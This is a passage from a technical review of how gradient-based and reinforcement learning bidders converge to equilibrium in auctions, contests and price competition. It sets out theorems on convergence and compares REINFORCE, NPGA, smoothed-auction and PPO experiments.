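where Q is a matrix and q a vector. Three conditions apply:

- For each a, the rates must sum to zero over all a′, so that probability only moves between bids.
- The rates towards other bids cannot be negative.
- Q must be symmetric, so Q(a′, a) = Q(a, a′).

The symmetry condition distinguishes semicoarse equilibria from correlated equilibria, a stricter concept that lets a bidder replace any one of its bids without changing the others.

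| Deviation that must not pay | Coarse | Semicoarse | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bid 0.4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Bid 0.4 instead of 0.3, and 0.3 instead of 0.4 | no | yes | yes |
| Bid 0.4 instead of 0.3, and change nothing else | no | no | yes |

Symmetry appears because these deviations are gradients of quadratic functions, whose second derivatives form a symmetric matrix. Let h be a quadratic function of the bidders' bid probabilities whose gradient is one of the allowed deviations. When the bidders follow their payoff gradients, h rises at a rate equal to the payoff they would gain from that deviation. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, h cannot grow without limit, so the average gain from the deviation must fall to zero or below.

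Bürgermeister and colleagues prove on this basis that the time average of projected gradient ascent approaches the semicoarse set. The projection moves the bid probabilities to the nearest valid distribution after each step. The step sizes must fall towards zero on average, but more slowly than 1/t. Each bidder has its own strategy, so the theorem covers separate learners. However, it assumes exact expected gradients and finite grids of values and bids.

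A linear program was again used to gauge the size of the semicoarse set by searching for the member furthest from equilibrium. There are infinitely many allowed deviations, but linear-programming duality replaces them with finitely many constraints. With two bidders and a grid spacing of 1/ξ, the program has on the order of ξ⁴ variables and ξ³ constraints. At ξ = 20 it has about 45,000 variables and takes 20 seconds to solve, and at ξ = 30 it has about 180,000 and takes 11 minutes.

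For F(v) = v², where the coarse set does not shrink, the largest squared distance in the semicoarse set fell roughly as 1/(10ξ). At ξ = 20, the root mean squared error can therefore be as large as about 0.07, a little more than one grid step. Because the squared distance falls in proportion to the grid spacing, halving this maximum error requires a grid four times as fine.

The set shrinks slowly when F is very convex or when nearly all values lie close together. In the second case, the auction resembles one with known values. Bürgermeister and colleagues examined that limit with two bidders who both have value 1. In the correlated equilibria, the bidders only place identical bids, at one of the three highest grid points, but the semicoarse set is much larger. Bürgermeister and colleagues suggest that describing gradient learners in such auctions may require an even narrower concept.

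The evidence for shrinkage beyond concave priors is entirely numerical, and the programs become unstable on finer grids. Individual results also depend on how the grid lines up with the equilibrium. With uniform values, for example, the distance zigzags as ξ increases because the equilibrium bids of v/2 lie on the grid only at some spacings.

### First-price auctions with known values

Bidders with known, fixed values are a hard case for the semicoarse approach. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) solves it with a stronger version of the same argument. Values are integers v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ …, and each bidder chooses a whole-number bid below its value. If the two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent, then on average the winner's value is at least v₁ − 2 and the seller's revenue is at least v₂ − 2. The other bidders may follow any strategy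 that keeps their bids below their values.

With values of 100 and 80, for example, the guarantees are 98 and 78. Because the gap between the values exceeds 2, the theorem also shows that the averages converge to 100 and 80, which is what a second-price auction would produce.

The proof eliminates low bids one group at a time. It can't simply remove dominated strategies, as economists often do, because learners using gradient ascent can keep playing even a strictly dominated strategy for a positive share of the time. Ahunbay and colleagues look for a function h that rises whenever a bidder uses the bid they want to eliminate. Because h cannot rise forever, the share of rounds with that bid must fall to zero. They then repeat the argument on the smaller game that remains, and combine the functions from all the stages into one that works for the whole game.

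Quadratic functions are enough for this when at least three bidders share the highest value. Ahunbay and Bichler proved last-iterate convergence of separate gradient learners for that case in an earlier paper. With fewer tied bidders, Ahunbay and colleagues had to use cubic functions. Deng and colleagues had already proved last-iterate convergence in some auctions for mean-based learners, which rarely choose a bid whose average past payoff is clearly below the best. These guarantees also depend on how many bidders tie for the highest value.

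In all of these theorems, each bidder has a single fixed value, so there is no prior and there are no bid functions. The theorem that uses cubic functions also concerns only averages, so the bids themselves may keep changing. Ahunbay and Bichler describe a result by Feng and colleagues that does cover private values. In a two-bidder first-price auction with uniform values on a regular grid, mean-based learners concentrate their bids within one grid step of equilibrium with high probability, but they must first bid at random for a long time.

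### Bidders with budgets

No-regret learning can be computationally intractable when bidders have spending constraints. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study repeated second-price auctions in which each advertiser has a budget or a required return on spending. Each advertiser bids its value times a multiplier that it adjusts over time. Yang and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can guarantee low regret for all advertisers at once while respecting their constraints, even if a platform coordinates the multipliers. The proof assumes that PPAD-hard problems, which include computing Nash equilibria in general games, have no efficient randomised algorithm.

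This does not apply to the auctions discussed so far, whose bidders have no budgets or return targets. Each of those bidders can guarantee itself low regret whatever its rivals do, so all of them can achieve it together. A constrained bidder has no such guarantee against arbitrary rivals. Yang and colleagues also simulated three constrained bidders using two common types of bidding algorithm. The bidders' multipliers cycled, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

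### The payoff gradient of a shared bid function

Bichler and colleagues proved last-iterate convergence for the first-price auction under symmetric self-play. Their guarantee therefore covers the final strategies, which researchers normally keep. All bidders use one bid function α, and the bid at each value moves in the direction of its own payoff gradient.

Suppose n bidders have independent values with distribution F and density f, and the rivals use α. A bid of b beats a rival whose value is below α⁻¹(b), so a bidder with value v expects

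(v − b) · F(α⁻¹(b))ⁿ⁻¹.

The derivative at the bidder's current bid, b = α(v), is

−F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1) f(v) F(v)ⁿ⁻² · (v − α(v)) / α′(v).

The first term is the cost of paying a higher price in auctions the bidder would have won anyway. The second is the gain from extra wins. It has the slope α′(v) in the denominator because a flat bid function packs the rivals' bids closely together, so a small raise beats many of them. With two bidders and uniform values, the formula simplifies to

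−v + (v − α(v)) / α′(v).

If both bidders bid 60% of their value, a bidder with value 0.8 has a gradient of −0.8 + 0.32/0.6, or about −0.27, and lowers its bid. At the equilibrium, α(v) = v/2, the gradient is zero at every value.

### Transport and damping

The proof follows the error y = α − v/2, the amount by which the current bid exceeds the equilibrium bid. Let t be learning time, the number of updates multiplied by the step size. Substituting α = v/2 + y into the gradient and letting the steps become very small gives

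∂y/∂t = −(v/α′) · ∂y/∂v − y/α′.

The first term on the right, transport, moves the pattern of errors towards higher values without changing the errors' size. The second, damping, shrinks every error towards zero.

These two terms explain why the strategy distance grew in the earlier example. At a value of 0.8, the error is 0.06, the slope of the bid function is 0.2, and the error falls by 0.3 per unit of value. Damping reduces the error at a rate of 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. But the errors at slightly lower values are larger, and transport moves them toward 0.8, which raises the error there at a rate of (0.8/0.2) × 0.3 = 1.2. The error therefore grows at a net rate of 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, the same as the payoff gradient at that bid.

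Transport cannot increase the largest error. At a smooth peak of the error, ∂y/∂v = 0, so transport vanishes and only damping remains. The slope α′ equals 1/2 at that point, so the peak shrinks at a rate of 2y. The same reasoning applies to the most negative error. In the example, the largest error is 0.15, at a value of 0.5, and it shrinks from the start even while the strategy distance is growing. This is why Bichler and colleagues measure progress by the largest error in the bid function rather than the root mean squared difference.

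The equation is easy to solve when bidders bid a fixed fraction s of their value. The fraction changes at the rate 1/s − 2, so it rises below 1/2 and falls above it. If all bidders start by bidding zero whatever their value, s reaches 0.4 at t = 0.20, 0.49 at t = 0.73 and 0.499 at t = 1.30.

A full proof has to deal with bid functions that aren't smooth. Where bidders pool, the slope is zero and the equation divides by zero. Even a smooth, strictly increasing bid function can develop a kink, and Bichler and colleagues construct one that does before t = 0.005. They use viscosity solutions, a standard way to extend such equations to functions with kinks. The central step is a comparison principle, under which a bid function that starts at or below another at every value stays there as both evolve. They then construct an upper barrier at v/2 + e(t) and a lower one at v/2 − e(t), cut off so that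 bids stay between zero and the bidder's value. The learned bid function starts between these barriers and stays there while e(t) shrinks to zero.

Learning converges from every continuous initial bid function that never decreases and never exceeds the bidder's value. This includes bidding one's full value, which is where Kohring and colleagues start their networks. Learning rates may also vary with the value and, within limits, with the bid, which changes the speed of learning but not the result.

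### Rates of convergence

If the density of values is at least f₋ > 0 everywhere, the largest error is at most e^(−f₋t) with two bidders. With three or more, it is at most

(1 + (n − 2) f₋ⁿ⁻¹ t)^(−1/(n − 2)),

which falls in proportion to t^(−1/(n − 2)). For uniform values f₋ is 1, which gives the following times.

| Bidders | Bound on the largest error | Time until the bound reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
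| 2 | e^(−t) | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/(1 + t) | 99 |
| 4 | (1 + 2t)^(−1/2) | about 5,000 |
| 5 | (1 + 3t)^(−1/3) | about 333,000 |

Learning slows with more rivals because bidders with low values rarely win and so get almost no gradient, as in the earlier ten-bidder auction. For every number of bidders, Bichler and colleagues give a starting point from which the error falls no faster than these rates, up to constant factors. Since errors at low values reduce utility so little, utility loss may become small much sooner than the largest error does.

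The theorem also bounds utility loss. With two bidders and uniform values, no bidder can gain more than six times the largest error by changing its bid, whatever its value.

In practice, the values lie on a grid and the updates have a finite size. Bichler and colleagues analyse such an algorithm, which puts a lower limit on the slope in the denominator to keep the gradient from becoming infinite where bidders pool. For uniform values, they prove that the largest error is at most 0.01 after about 9,100 updates with two bidders and about 1.5 billion with three. These counts are upper limits for one cautious choice of grid and step size. If the gradient estimates are noisy but correct on average, and the steps decrease at a suitable rate, the algorithm still converges with probability 1 to the resting point of the chosen grid. That point approaches the true equilibrium only as the grid becomes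 finer and the limit on the slope is relaxed.

### Games inside and outside the theorem

The transport and damping terms appear in every game with two properties. First, with the winner held fixed, the effect of a small change in a bid does not depend on the level of the bid. Second, the change in payoff from overtaking a rival is linear in the bid. A first-price auction has both properties, because a slightly higher bid costs the same extra amount per win at any level, and overtaking a rival is worth v − b.

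Bichler and colleagues call these Möbius pricing games. Besides first-price auctions, the class includes:

- pay-as-bid auctions of several identical units to bidders who each want one;
- auctions of ranked advertising slots in which winners pay their own bids;
- price competition in which the cheapest firm serves a fixed demand;
- variants with a random number of rivals, proportional platform fees, or certain kinds of related values.

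Risk aversion breaks the second property because it makes the benefit of winning a nonlinear function of v − b. In an all-pay auction, the bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, so overtaking a rival is worth the full prize at any bid, and the damping term does not arise in the same form. Price competition also falls outside the class if customers buy less at higher prices. Learning may still converge in games outside the class. For all-pay auctions, Ahunbay and Bichler's uniqueness result gives a separate reason to expect convergence, at least for time averages.

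Convergence also doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in every game of the class. Bichler and colleagues construct a price competition in which the winner's profit contains an extra term of adjustable size. The term has no effect on the gradient at the firms' current prices, so the learners converge to the same prices whatever its size. When the term is large enough, those prices are not an equilibrium, because a firm with zero cost could gain by raising its price from 1/2 to 2/3. This cannot happen in auctions where the payoff is a profit margin times a chance of winning, including the first-price auction with independent values.

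### From the theorems to independent networks

Independent REINFORCE or PPO bidders have private values and separate strategies, and researchers evaluate their final bid functions. Each theorem in the table below leaves out at least one of these three features.

| Source | Private values | Separate strategies | Final bid functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahunbay and Bichler, all-pay auctions | yes | only numerically | no |
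| Bürgermeister and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Ahunbay and colleagues | no | yes | no |
| Bichler and colleagues | yes | no | yes |

Giving each bidder its own strategy changes the learning equation. In the earlier example, bidder A bids half its value and bidder B bids 40%, so A overpays whenever its value is above 0.8. The gradient lowers A's bids at those values, moving A away from the equilibrium bid function it started with, while B's bids rise towards equilibrium. A's largest error therefore grows from zero, which could not happen if the bidders shared a bid function.

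The comparison principle no longer applies here, because each bidder's gradient depends on the slope of the other's bid function. Starting both bidders from the same bid function doesn't solve the problem either, because different learning rates or independent sampling noise would soon make their bid functions differ. Bichler and colleagues leave open whether independent learners converge.

The theorem also assumes that the bid at each value moves only according to its own gradient, whereas changing a neural network's shared parameters moves many bids at once. REINFORCE and PPO differ further from the theorem's setting because they train a distribution of bids whose spread changes during learning, and PPO clips its updates. Even for a single shared network, the proof would therefore also have to show that the network's joint updates stay close enough to the separate updates the theorem assumes.

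## Experiments in single-round auctions with known equilibria

In single-round auctions with a known equilibrium, bidders trained with REINFORCE end up close to it when one item is for sale, but much further from it when they bid on eight items at once. The main evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Kohring and colleagues compared REINFORCE with two methods that estimate the gradient differently. A 2024 study tested PPO on a wider range of auctions but measured the results less precisely.

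### Perturbing the network's weights

Neural pseudogradient ascent (NPGA), which Heidekrüger and colleagues proposed in 2021, compares whole networks instead of single bids. At each step it makes 64 copies of a bidder's network and adds small random changes to the weights of each copy. Every copy then bids against the rivals' current networks in the full batch of auctions. The gradient estimate is

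(1/τ²) × the average over copies of (payoff gain × change in weights),

where the payoff gain is relative to the original network and τ is the standard deviation of the changes.

Suppose a bidder's network in the running example had a single weight, the fraction of its value that it bids, currently 0.40. The rival bids half its value. On average, a copy that bids 0.41 of its value earns 0.00127 more than the original, and a copy that bids 0.39 earns 0.00140 less. With τ = 0.01, the formula gives 0.133, which is the true slope. The jump in payoff at the winning threshold doesn't cause a problem, because NPGA averages payoffs over the batch before comparing them, and the average changes smoothly with the weights. But every step takes 64 passes through the batch.

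Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues argue in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that NPGA must reach at least a local equilibrium when all bidders share a network, because their common payoff then acts as a potential function. The running example contradicts this, since the common payoff there is highest when both bidders bid zero rather than at the equilibrium. NPGA avoids zero bids because it perturbs one bidder at a time while the rivals' networks stay fixed. The evidence that NPGA reaches equilibrium is therefore experimental.

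### Splitting the item

Kohring and colleagues' own method changes the auction so that ordinary gradients work. Instead of giving the whole item to the highest bidder, the smoothed auction divides it according to a softmax. Bidder i receives the share

exp(bᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ/λ),

where the temperature λ sets the amount of smoothing. In the first-price version, the price is the highest bid, and each bidder pays it in proportion to its share.

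Suppose the bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.3 and λ is 0.01. If the rival bids 0.1, the bidder gets almost all of the item, and its payoff has a slope of −1, as in the real auction. If the rival bids 0.31, the bidder gets 27% of the item, and a slightly higher bid would get it noticeably more. The slope is then about +9.6, compared with zero in the real auction. The average slope against a rival who bids half its value is +0.4, which is the true slope of the expected payoff. Differentiating the real auction's payoffs gave an average of −0.6.

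Smoothing biases expected payoffs, but Kohring and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times λ if bid functions rise with value and are nowhere too flat. An ε-equilibrium of the smoothed auction is therefore an (ε + O(λ))-equilibrium of the real one. In the running example, the bound on the change in a bidder's ex ante payoff is about 3.4λ, or 0.034 at λ = 0.01. The actual change at equilibrium is about 0.0003.

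The distortion mostly affects bidders with high values. A bidder with value 1 should bid 0.5 against a rival that bids half its value, but in the smoothed auction its best bid is about 0.48, because the rival never bids above 0.5 and raising the bid from 0.48 to 0.5 gains little extra share. A lower temperature λ reduces this error but makes the gradient noisier, because the slope near the threshold grows as 1/λ and fewer auctions fall in this steep region.

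### The 2023 comparison

Kohring and colleagues trained bidders in first-price and second-price auctions of one, two, four and eight items. Values were uniform between 0 and 1 and independent across items, and a bundle was worth the sum of its items' values, so the equilibrium bid for each item is the same as if it were sold alone. Each method ran five times per auction for 2,000 steps per run, and the smoothed version used a temperature of 0.01. Each cell in the table gives the average strategy distance followed by the average worst interim loss.

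| Format | Items | REINFORCE | NPGA | Smoothed auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.021 / 0.003 | 0.011 / 0.005 | 0.005 / 0.004 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.041 / 0.016 | 0.013 / 0.010 | 0.008 / 0.006 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.064 / 0.039 | 0.028 / 0.021 | 0.015 / 0.011 |
| First-price | 8 | 0.187 / 0.331 | 0.104 / 0.127 | 0.036 / 0.034 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.028 / 0.002 | 0.012 / 0.002 | 0.004 / 0.001 |
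| Second-price | 2 | 0.082 / 0.009 | 0.018 / 0.003 | 0.007 / 0.002 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.140 / 0.028 | 0.043 / 0.011 | 0.029 / 0.006 |
| Second-price | 8 | 0.320 / 0.262 | 0.214 / 0.299 | 0.074 / 0.020 |

With one item, all three methods come close to equilibrium. In the first-price auction, REINFORCE has the largest strategy distance but the smallest loss. The losses differ by at most 0.002, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs for the other two methods, so they don't separate the methods, although the distances do. If REINFORCE's distance of 0.021 came entirely from bidding too small a fraction of value, its bidders would bid about 46% of their values instead of 50%.

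With eight items, REINFORCE does much worse on both measures. Its results also vary widely between runs. In the first-price auction, the standard deviation is 0.073 for distance and 0.169 for loss, compared with 0.003 and 0.009 for the smoothed auction.

The loss increases partly because payoffs add up across items, so making the same mistake on each of eight items produces eight times the loss of making it on one. The smoothed auction's first-price loss rises by roughly that factor, from 0.004 to 0.034. REINFORCE's loss rises by a factor of about 110, so its bids for each item must also have become much worse.

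The eight-item losses may be too low for every method. Kohring and colleagues estimated the best response from 1,024 alternative bids, which would be spaced about 0.001 apart for one item. A grid of the same size over eight bids would allow only two or three possible bids per item. Strategy distance doesn't have this problem, and REINFORCE also does much worse than the smoothed auction on that measure.

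In the second-price auctions, the initial supervised training to bid one's value put the networks almost at the equilibrium. These results therefore show how well each method stays near an equilibrium, but not whether it can find one from farther away. With eight items, REINFORCE ended at a distance of 0.320 from equilibrium, so it probably moved away from a nearly correct strategy.

### Why eight items are harder than one

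A likely reason is that REINFORCE updates the probability of each bid using the payoff from the whole auction. Suppose a bidder bids slightly too high on the third item but wins the other seven at low prices. The large total payoff makes the high bid on the third item more likely in future, although that bid had nothing to do with the other wins. These effects cancel on average but add noise to every gradient estimate.

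In the two-bidder first-price auction at equilibrium, the mean squared payoff is 0.0625 with one item and 2.06 with eight. Without a baseline, REINFORCE would therefore need about 33 times as many auctions with eight items as with one to estimate the gradient for a single item's bid equally precisely. A baseline would remove part of the noise in this estimate. Multiplying each bid's score by the payoff from that item alone would also remove part of it, since the items are sold independently. Kohring and colleagues list neither change among their settings for REINFORCE.

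The smoothed auction separates the items automatically, because the derivative of one item's payoff with respect to the bid on another is zero. NPGA has a different difficulty in that it explores only 64 random directions at each step, while the network has 141 weights and biases with one item and 288 with eight.

Kohring and colleagues also measured the variance of the gradient estimates during training in the single-item first-price auction. REINFORCE's variance rose rapidly as its randomised bids approached the deterministic equilibrium, as expected when the spread of bids shrinks. The smoothed auction's estimates had lower variance than NPGA's at all temperatures above 0.002.

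### Whether a longer run would close the gap

Kohring and colleagues conclude that REINFORCE is "unable to learn high quality strategies due to its high variance". Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that REINFORCE learns less from the same number of steps. They don't report a longer run that would show where its learning eventually stops.

The times per step, in seconds, show how much room there was for one.

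| Format and items | REINFORCE | NPGA | Smoothed auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 1 | 0.009 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| First-price, 8 | 0.012 | 0.206 | 0.012 |
| Second-price, 1 | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.011 |
| Second-price, 8 | 0.031 | 0.869 | 0.043 |

For one first-price item, a full REINFORCE run took about 18 seconds and an NPGA run took more than five minutes. In the time NPGA took, REINFORCE could have run for about 34,000 steps, or used 17 times as many auctions in each step, which would have cut the noise in its gradients by a factor of about four. NPGA's lead over REINFORCE may therefore disappear when both get equal computing time. The smoothed auction's lead is more likely to hold, since in first-price auctions it took no longer per step than REINFORCE.

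Training for more steps might not be enough. With a fixed learning rate, noisy updates keep moving the bids around the equilibrium however long training continues. Larger batches, a lower learning rate towards the end of training, or a baseline in the gradient estimator would reduce this fluctuation.

Kohring and colleagues varied the batch size only for the smoothed auction, choosing the best temperature for each size. The strategy distance fell from 0.0177 with 1,024 auctions per step to 0.0044 with 16,384, but only to 0.0042 with about 4.2 million. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the smoothed auction's remaining error. The same test for REINFORCE would show how much of its larger error comes from noise, and it would take very little compute.

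More bidders also make learning harder. In the smoothed auction, the best accuracy that Kohring and colleagues reached at any temperature got worse as they went from two bidders to four. In *Learning Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Auction Games via Approximate Best Response*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that convergence with existing methods depends quadratically on the number of bidders in a classic symmetric auction. They instead train bidders on an objective based on an approximate best response. They prove that the local convergence rate of this method doesn't depend on the number of bidders, and they find faster learning in experiments on several auction formats.

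### PPO on a wider range of formats

PPO's learned baseline and its limit on each update address two of REINFORCE's weaknesses, but Kohring and colleagues did not include PPO in their comparison. The thesis that grew out of this work, Kohring's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Computation of Market Equilibria* (2024), describes PPO as a possible alternative still to be explored. PPO is worth exploring partly because it needs only payoffs from the simulator, whereas the smoothing technique so far covers only items sold independently.

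*Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) provides the broadest test of PPO against known equilibrium bid functions, most of which come from classical single-item theory. It covers about eleven auction formats, including ones with private or interdependent values and symmetric or asymmetric bidders. PPO's learned bids are generally close to the equilibrium bids, so its success extends beyond the uniform first-price case.

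The study presents its results mainly as plots of learned bids against the formula, which makes it hard to judge how closely they match. On a plot with axes from 0 to 1, two lines that are 0.01 apart almost touch. Such plots can rule out large errors, such as bidding 40% of value instead of 50%, but they can barely distinguish REINFORCE's single-item distance of 0.021 from the smoothed auction's 0.005. Plots also can't show whether PPO does better than REINFORCE when bidders submit many bids at once. The study's warning about policy collapse as the spread of bids declines suggests that PPO reduces the noise problem without removing it.

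### Tests since 2024

No later study appears to repeat the 2023 comparison with PPO included. Newer work mostly tests related learners or uses gradient learning as a tool.

*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) reports that the time-averaged bids of two bidders come very close to equilibrium. Its learners satisfy a stronger condition than no-regret learning, since they also cannot gain by replacing every instance of one bid with another. However, they are not policy-gradient learners, and the result doesn't cover their final strategies.

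In 2026, Naboulsi trained PPO bidders in small takeover auctions scored as zero-sum games. PPO did better than other learning methods but was less accurate than exact solvers.

Ho, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design*, use gradient learning as one component of a method for finding auction rules that raise the seller's revenue when bidders respond strategically. The method computes the bidders' equilibrium by gradient dynamics, adjusts the rules, and repeats. Its convergence theorem assumes that the bidders' game is strongly monotone, a condition that first-price auctions violate. In practice, Ho and colleagues therefore start each search for an equilibrium from the previous solution and follow a local equilibrium as the rules change.

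For this use, the accuracy of the bids themselves matters. If both bidders in the running example bid 40% of their value, each loses only about 3% of the best payoff available against its rival, but the seller's revenue falls by 20%, from 0.333 to 0.267. Utility loss grows with the square of a small bidding error, whereas revenue changes in proportion to it. A designer who relied on utility loss alone could therefore misjudge revenue considerably, but comparing the bids with the equilibrium formula shows the error directly.

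### What a match with a formula can show

A close match between the learned bids and the known equilibrium shows that one training procedure reached that equilibrium from one starting point. It is also evidence that the simulator is correct, because a mistake in the payment rule would usually produce different bids. But the few auctions with known formulas mostly have one item or symmetric bidders, and their equilibrium bids tend to rise smoothly with value. A small network can easily represent such bid functions, so success in these auctions may overstate how well the learners do in others.

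All bidders in the 2023 comparison shared one network, so its results are not direct evidence about independent learners.

Less standard markets with known equilibria provide somewhat broader tests. Kohring's thesis includes sealed-bid bargaining, in which a buyer and a seller each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. When the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are uniform between 0 and 1, one equilibrium has the buyer bid 2v/3 + 1/12 and the seller ask 2c/3 + 1/4. Kohring reports robust convergence in simulations of such markets. He also proves that gradient learners restricted to straight-line strategies converge to this equilibrium if they start close enough and have exact gradients. The proof relies on a computer calculation of whether small errors near the equilibrium grow or shrink, which gave the same result for eleven ways of splitting the gains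 from trade.

Researchers can also test a method on a known case before applying it to an unknown one. Bichler and colleagues (2021) studied an auction of two items with two local bidders, who each want one item, and a global bidder who wants both. NPGA almost exactly reproduced the known equilibria for risk-neutral bidders, including cases where the local bidders' values were correlated. The researchers then made the local bidders risk-averse, a case with no available formula for the equilibrium. Under a payment rule that governments have used to sell spectrum licences, the auction's efficiency rose from about 84% with risk-neutral bidders to about 98% at the strongest risk aversion tested.

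The match in the risk-neutral case makes the second result more credible but can't confirm it, because risk aversion changes both the payoffs and the gradients. To check the new strategies, Bichler and colleagues had to search for profitable deviations. They used about 17 billion simulated auctions for each estimate of a bidder's utility loss.

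## Experiments in multi-stage auctions, contests and price competition

Kohring and colleagues left PPO out of their comparison. Pieroth and colleagues compared it with REINFORCE on games with up to four stages. In games with a known equilibrium, both algorithms end very close to it, and PPO usually ends closer. In variants without a known equilibrium, the estimated utility losses are mostly small, and neither algorithm is consistently better.

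### Ten runs with nearly the same settings

The study covers sequential auctions, an elimination contest, and price competition between a leader and a follower. Each game has a standard version with a known equilibrium. Pieroth and colleagues also test variants in which some players are stronger than others, the players' private information is related, or the players are averse to risk. They know of no equilibrium formula for most of these variants, so they use their verifier to estimate how much each player could gain by changing strategy while its rivals keep the strategies they learned.

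They run training ten times in each setting, for 10,000 iterations per run. If every iteration plays each of the 20,000 parallel games once, a run takes 200 million games, less than half as many as in the 2023 comparison. One network handles all the stages of a game. Players share this network in symmetric games and have separate networks in other games, so only some of the results concern independent learners.

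The learning rate is 8 × 10⁻⁶ in the auctions and the contest and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in price competition, and σ starts at about 0.05. Pieroth and colleagues left the other settings at the defaults of Stable-Baselines3, a widely used software library, with three exceptions, all in the contest.

| Version of the contest | Algorithm | Learning rate | Initial σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bids revealed | REINFORCE | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.135 |
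| Unequal contestants | REINFORCE | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.135 |
| Risk-averse contestants | PPO | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 |

According to Pieroth's publication list, *Management Science* published the study in 2025 as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Multistage Auctions and Contests*. The journal's technical appendix has the same hyperparameters and the same losses for risk-averse firms as the preprint, but a finer verifier grid for price competition, with 256 points per dimension instead of 128.

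### Sequential sales

In the sequential auctions, a seller offers T identical objects one at a time to N bidders. Each bidder wants only one object and leaves after winning. With values uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v has these equilibrium bids in round t:

- first-price: v · (N − T)/(N − t + 1)
- second-price: v · (N − T)/(N − t)

Pieroth and colleagues always use one more bidder than there are objects. With four objects and five bidders, first-price bidders therefore bid 1/5, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 of their value in successive rounds.

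Early bids are low because a loser gets another chance. In the second-price sale of two objects to three bidders, suppose a bidder with value 0.8 loses the first object to a rival with almost the same value. The remaining rival's value then lies anywhere between 0 and 0.8. In the last round, the bidder bids 0.8, wins, and pays the remaining rival's value, which is 0.4 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 to the bidder, so it should pay no more than 0.4 for the first object. This limit is half the bidder's value, which matches the formula.

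The table gives the strategy distance, averaged over rounds, and the verifier's estimate of the utility loss.

| Format | Objects | Distance, REINFORCE | Distance, PPO | Loss, REINFORCE | Loss, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1 | 0.0060 | 0.0047 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 2 | 0.0098 | 0.0054 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| First-price | 4 | 0.0110 | 0.0056 | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
| Second-price | 1 | 0.0091 | 0.0063 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
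| Second-price | 2 | 0.0075 | 0.0068 | 0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Second-price | 4 | 0.0140 | 0.0072 | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |

PPO has the smaller distance in all six cases. The difference is about three or more times its standard error in five of them, but well within the variation between runs in the second-price sale of two objects. In the first-price format, REINFORCE's distance nearly doubles between one object and four, while PPO's barely changes. One possible explanation is that the value network replaces the random outcomes of later rounds with a prediction, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect.

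The losses are small relative to payoffs. The largest, 0.0050, is 1.5% of each bidder's expected payoff of 1/3 in the second-price sale of four objects. When rivals play the known equilibrium, no average loss exceeds 0.0003. These losses are too small to rank the algorithms by. In the single-object first-price auction, for example, the loss should be twice the squared distance, or 0.00007 for REINFORCE and 0.00004 for PPO, but the measured losses vary by 0.0001 to 0.0002 between runs.

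That single-object auction is the running example, so the result also shows that REINFORCE's noise doesn't have to prevent it from learning accurate bids there. REINFORCE reaches a distance of 0.006, down from 0.021 in the 2023 comparison, with fewer simulated auctions but five times as many updates. The networks are also larger, and this version of REINFORCE normalises its payoffs. The experiments don't show which of these changes helped.

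*Approximating Auction Equilibria with Reinforcement Learning* also reports that self-play produces near-optimal bids in multi-round auctions with known equilibria, so the evidence on sequential auctions comes from more than one research group.

### A contest with a semi-final and a final

The elimination contest has four players, whose values for a single prize are drawn uniformly between 1 and 1.5. They first compete in two pairs. Everyone pays their bid, and the higher bidder in each pair goes through to the final. Before the final, each finalist learns either the other's value or the other's winning bid. In the final, a player's chance of winning is their bid divided by the sum of the two bids, and both players again pay their bids.

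Suppose the finalists' values are v and w, and they bid a and b. The first player's expected payoff from the final is v · a/(a + b) − a, which is highest when vb = (a + b)². The second player's condition is wa = (a + b)². Solving the two together gives

a = v²w/(v + w)².

With values of 1.4 and 1.2, the finalists bid 0.35 and 0.30, and the stronger one wins 54% of the time.

Revealing bids instead of values gives contestants a reason to bluff, because each finalist infers its opponent's value from that opponent's first bid. An opponent who looks stronger can discourage a finalist or lead it to bid more, depending on who is ahead. The equilibrium formula has a separate term for this effect, but the term is never larger than about 0.0012. For example, a contestant with a value of 1.25 bids about 0.119 without the term and 0.118 with it.

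| Revealed before the final | Round | Distance, REINFORCE | Distance, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | first | 0.0059 | 0.0029 |
| Values | final | 0.0060 | 0.0013 |
| Bids | first | 0.0072 | 0.0029 |
| Bids | final | 0.0066 | 0.0014 |

PPO is at least twice as close to equilibrium in every row. Both algorithms learn the contest well, but the results don't show that either learned to bluff, because even PPO's first-round error is more than twice the largest bluffing term.

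The losses against equilibrium rivals are at most 0.0002, but each player's expected equilibrium payoff is also small, about 0.04, because the players spend much of the prize's value competing for it. The verifier's highest estimate in the standard contest, 0.0013 for REINFORCE with revealed values, is therefore about 3% of the payoff.

Pieroth and colleagues also removed a source of noise: their simulator credits each finalist with its value times its chance of winning, rather than drawing a winner at random. For the finalist with value 1.4, a random draw would have added a standard deviation of 0.70 to a payoff of about 0.41. Learners that see only whether they won would have a harder problem.

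### A price leader and a follower

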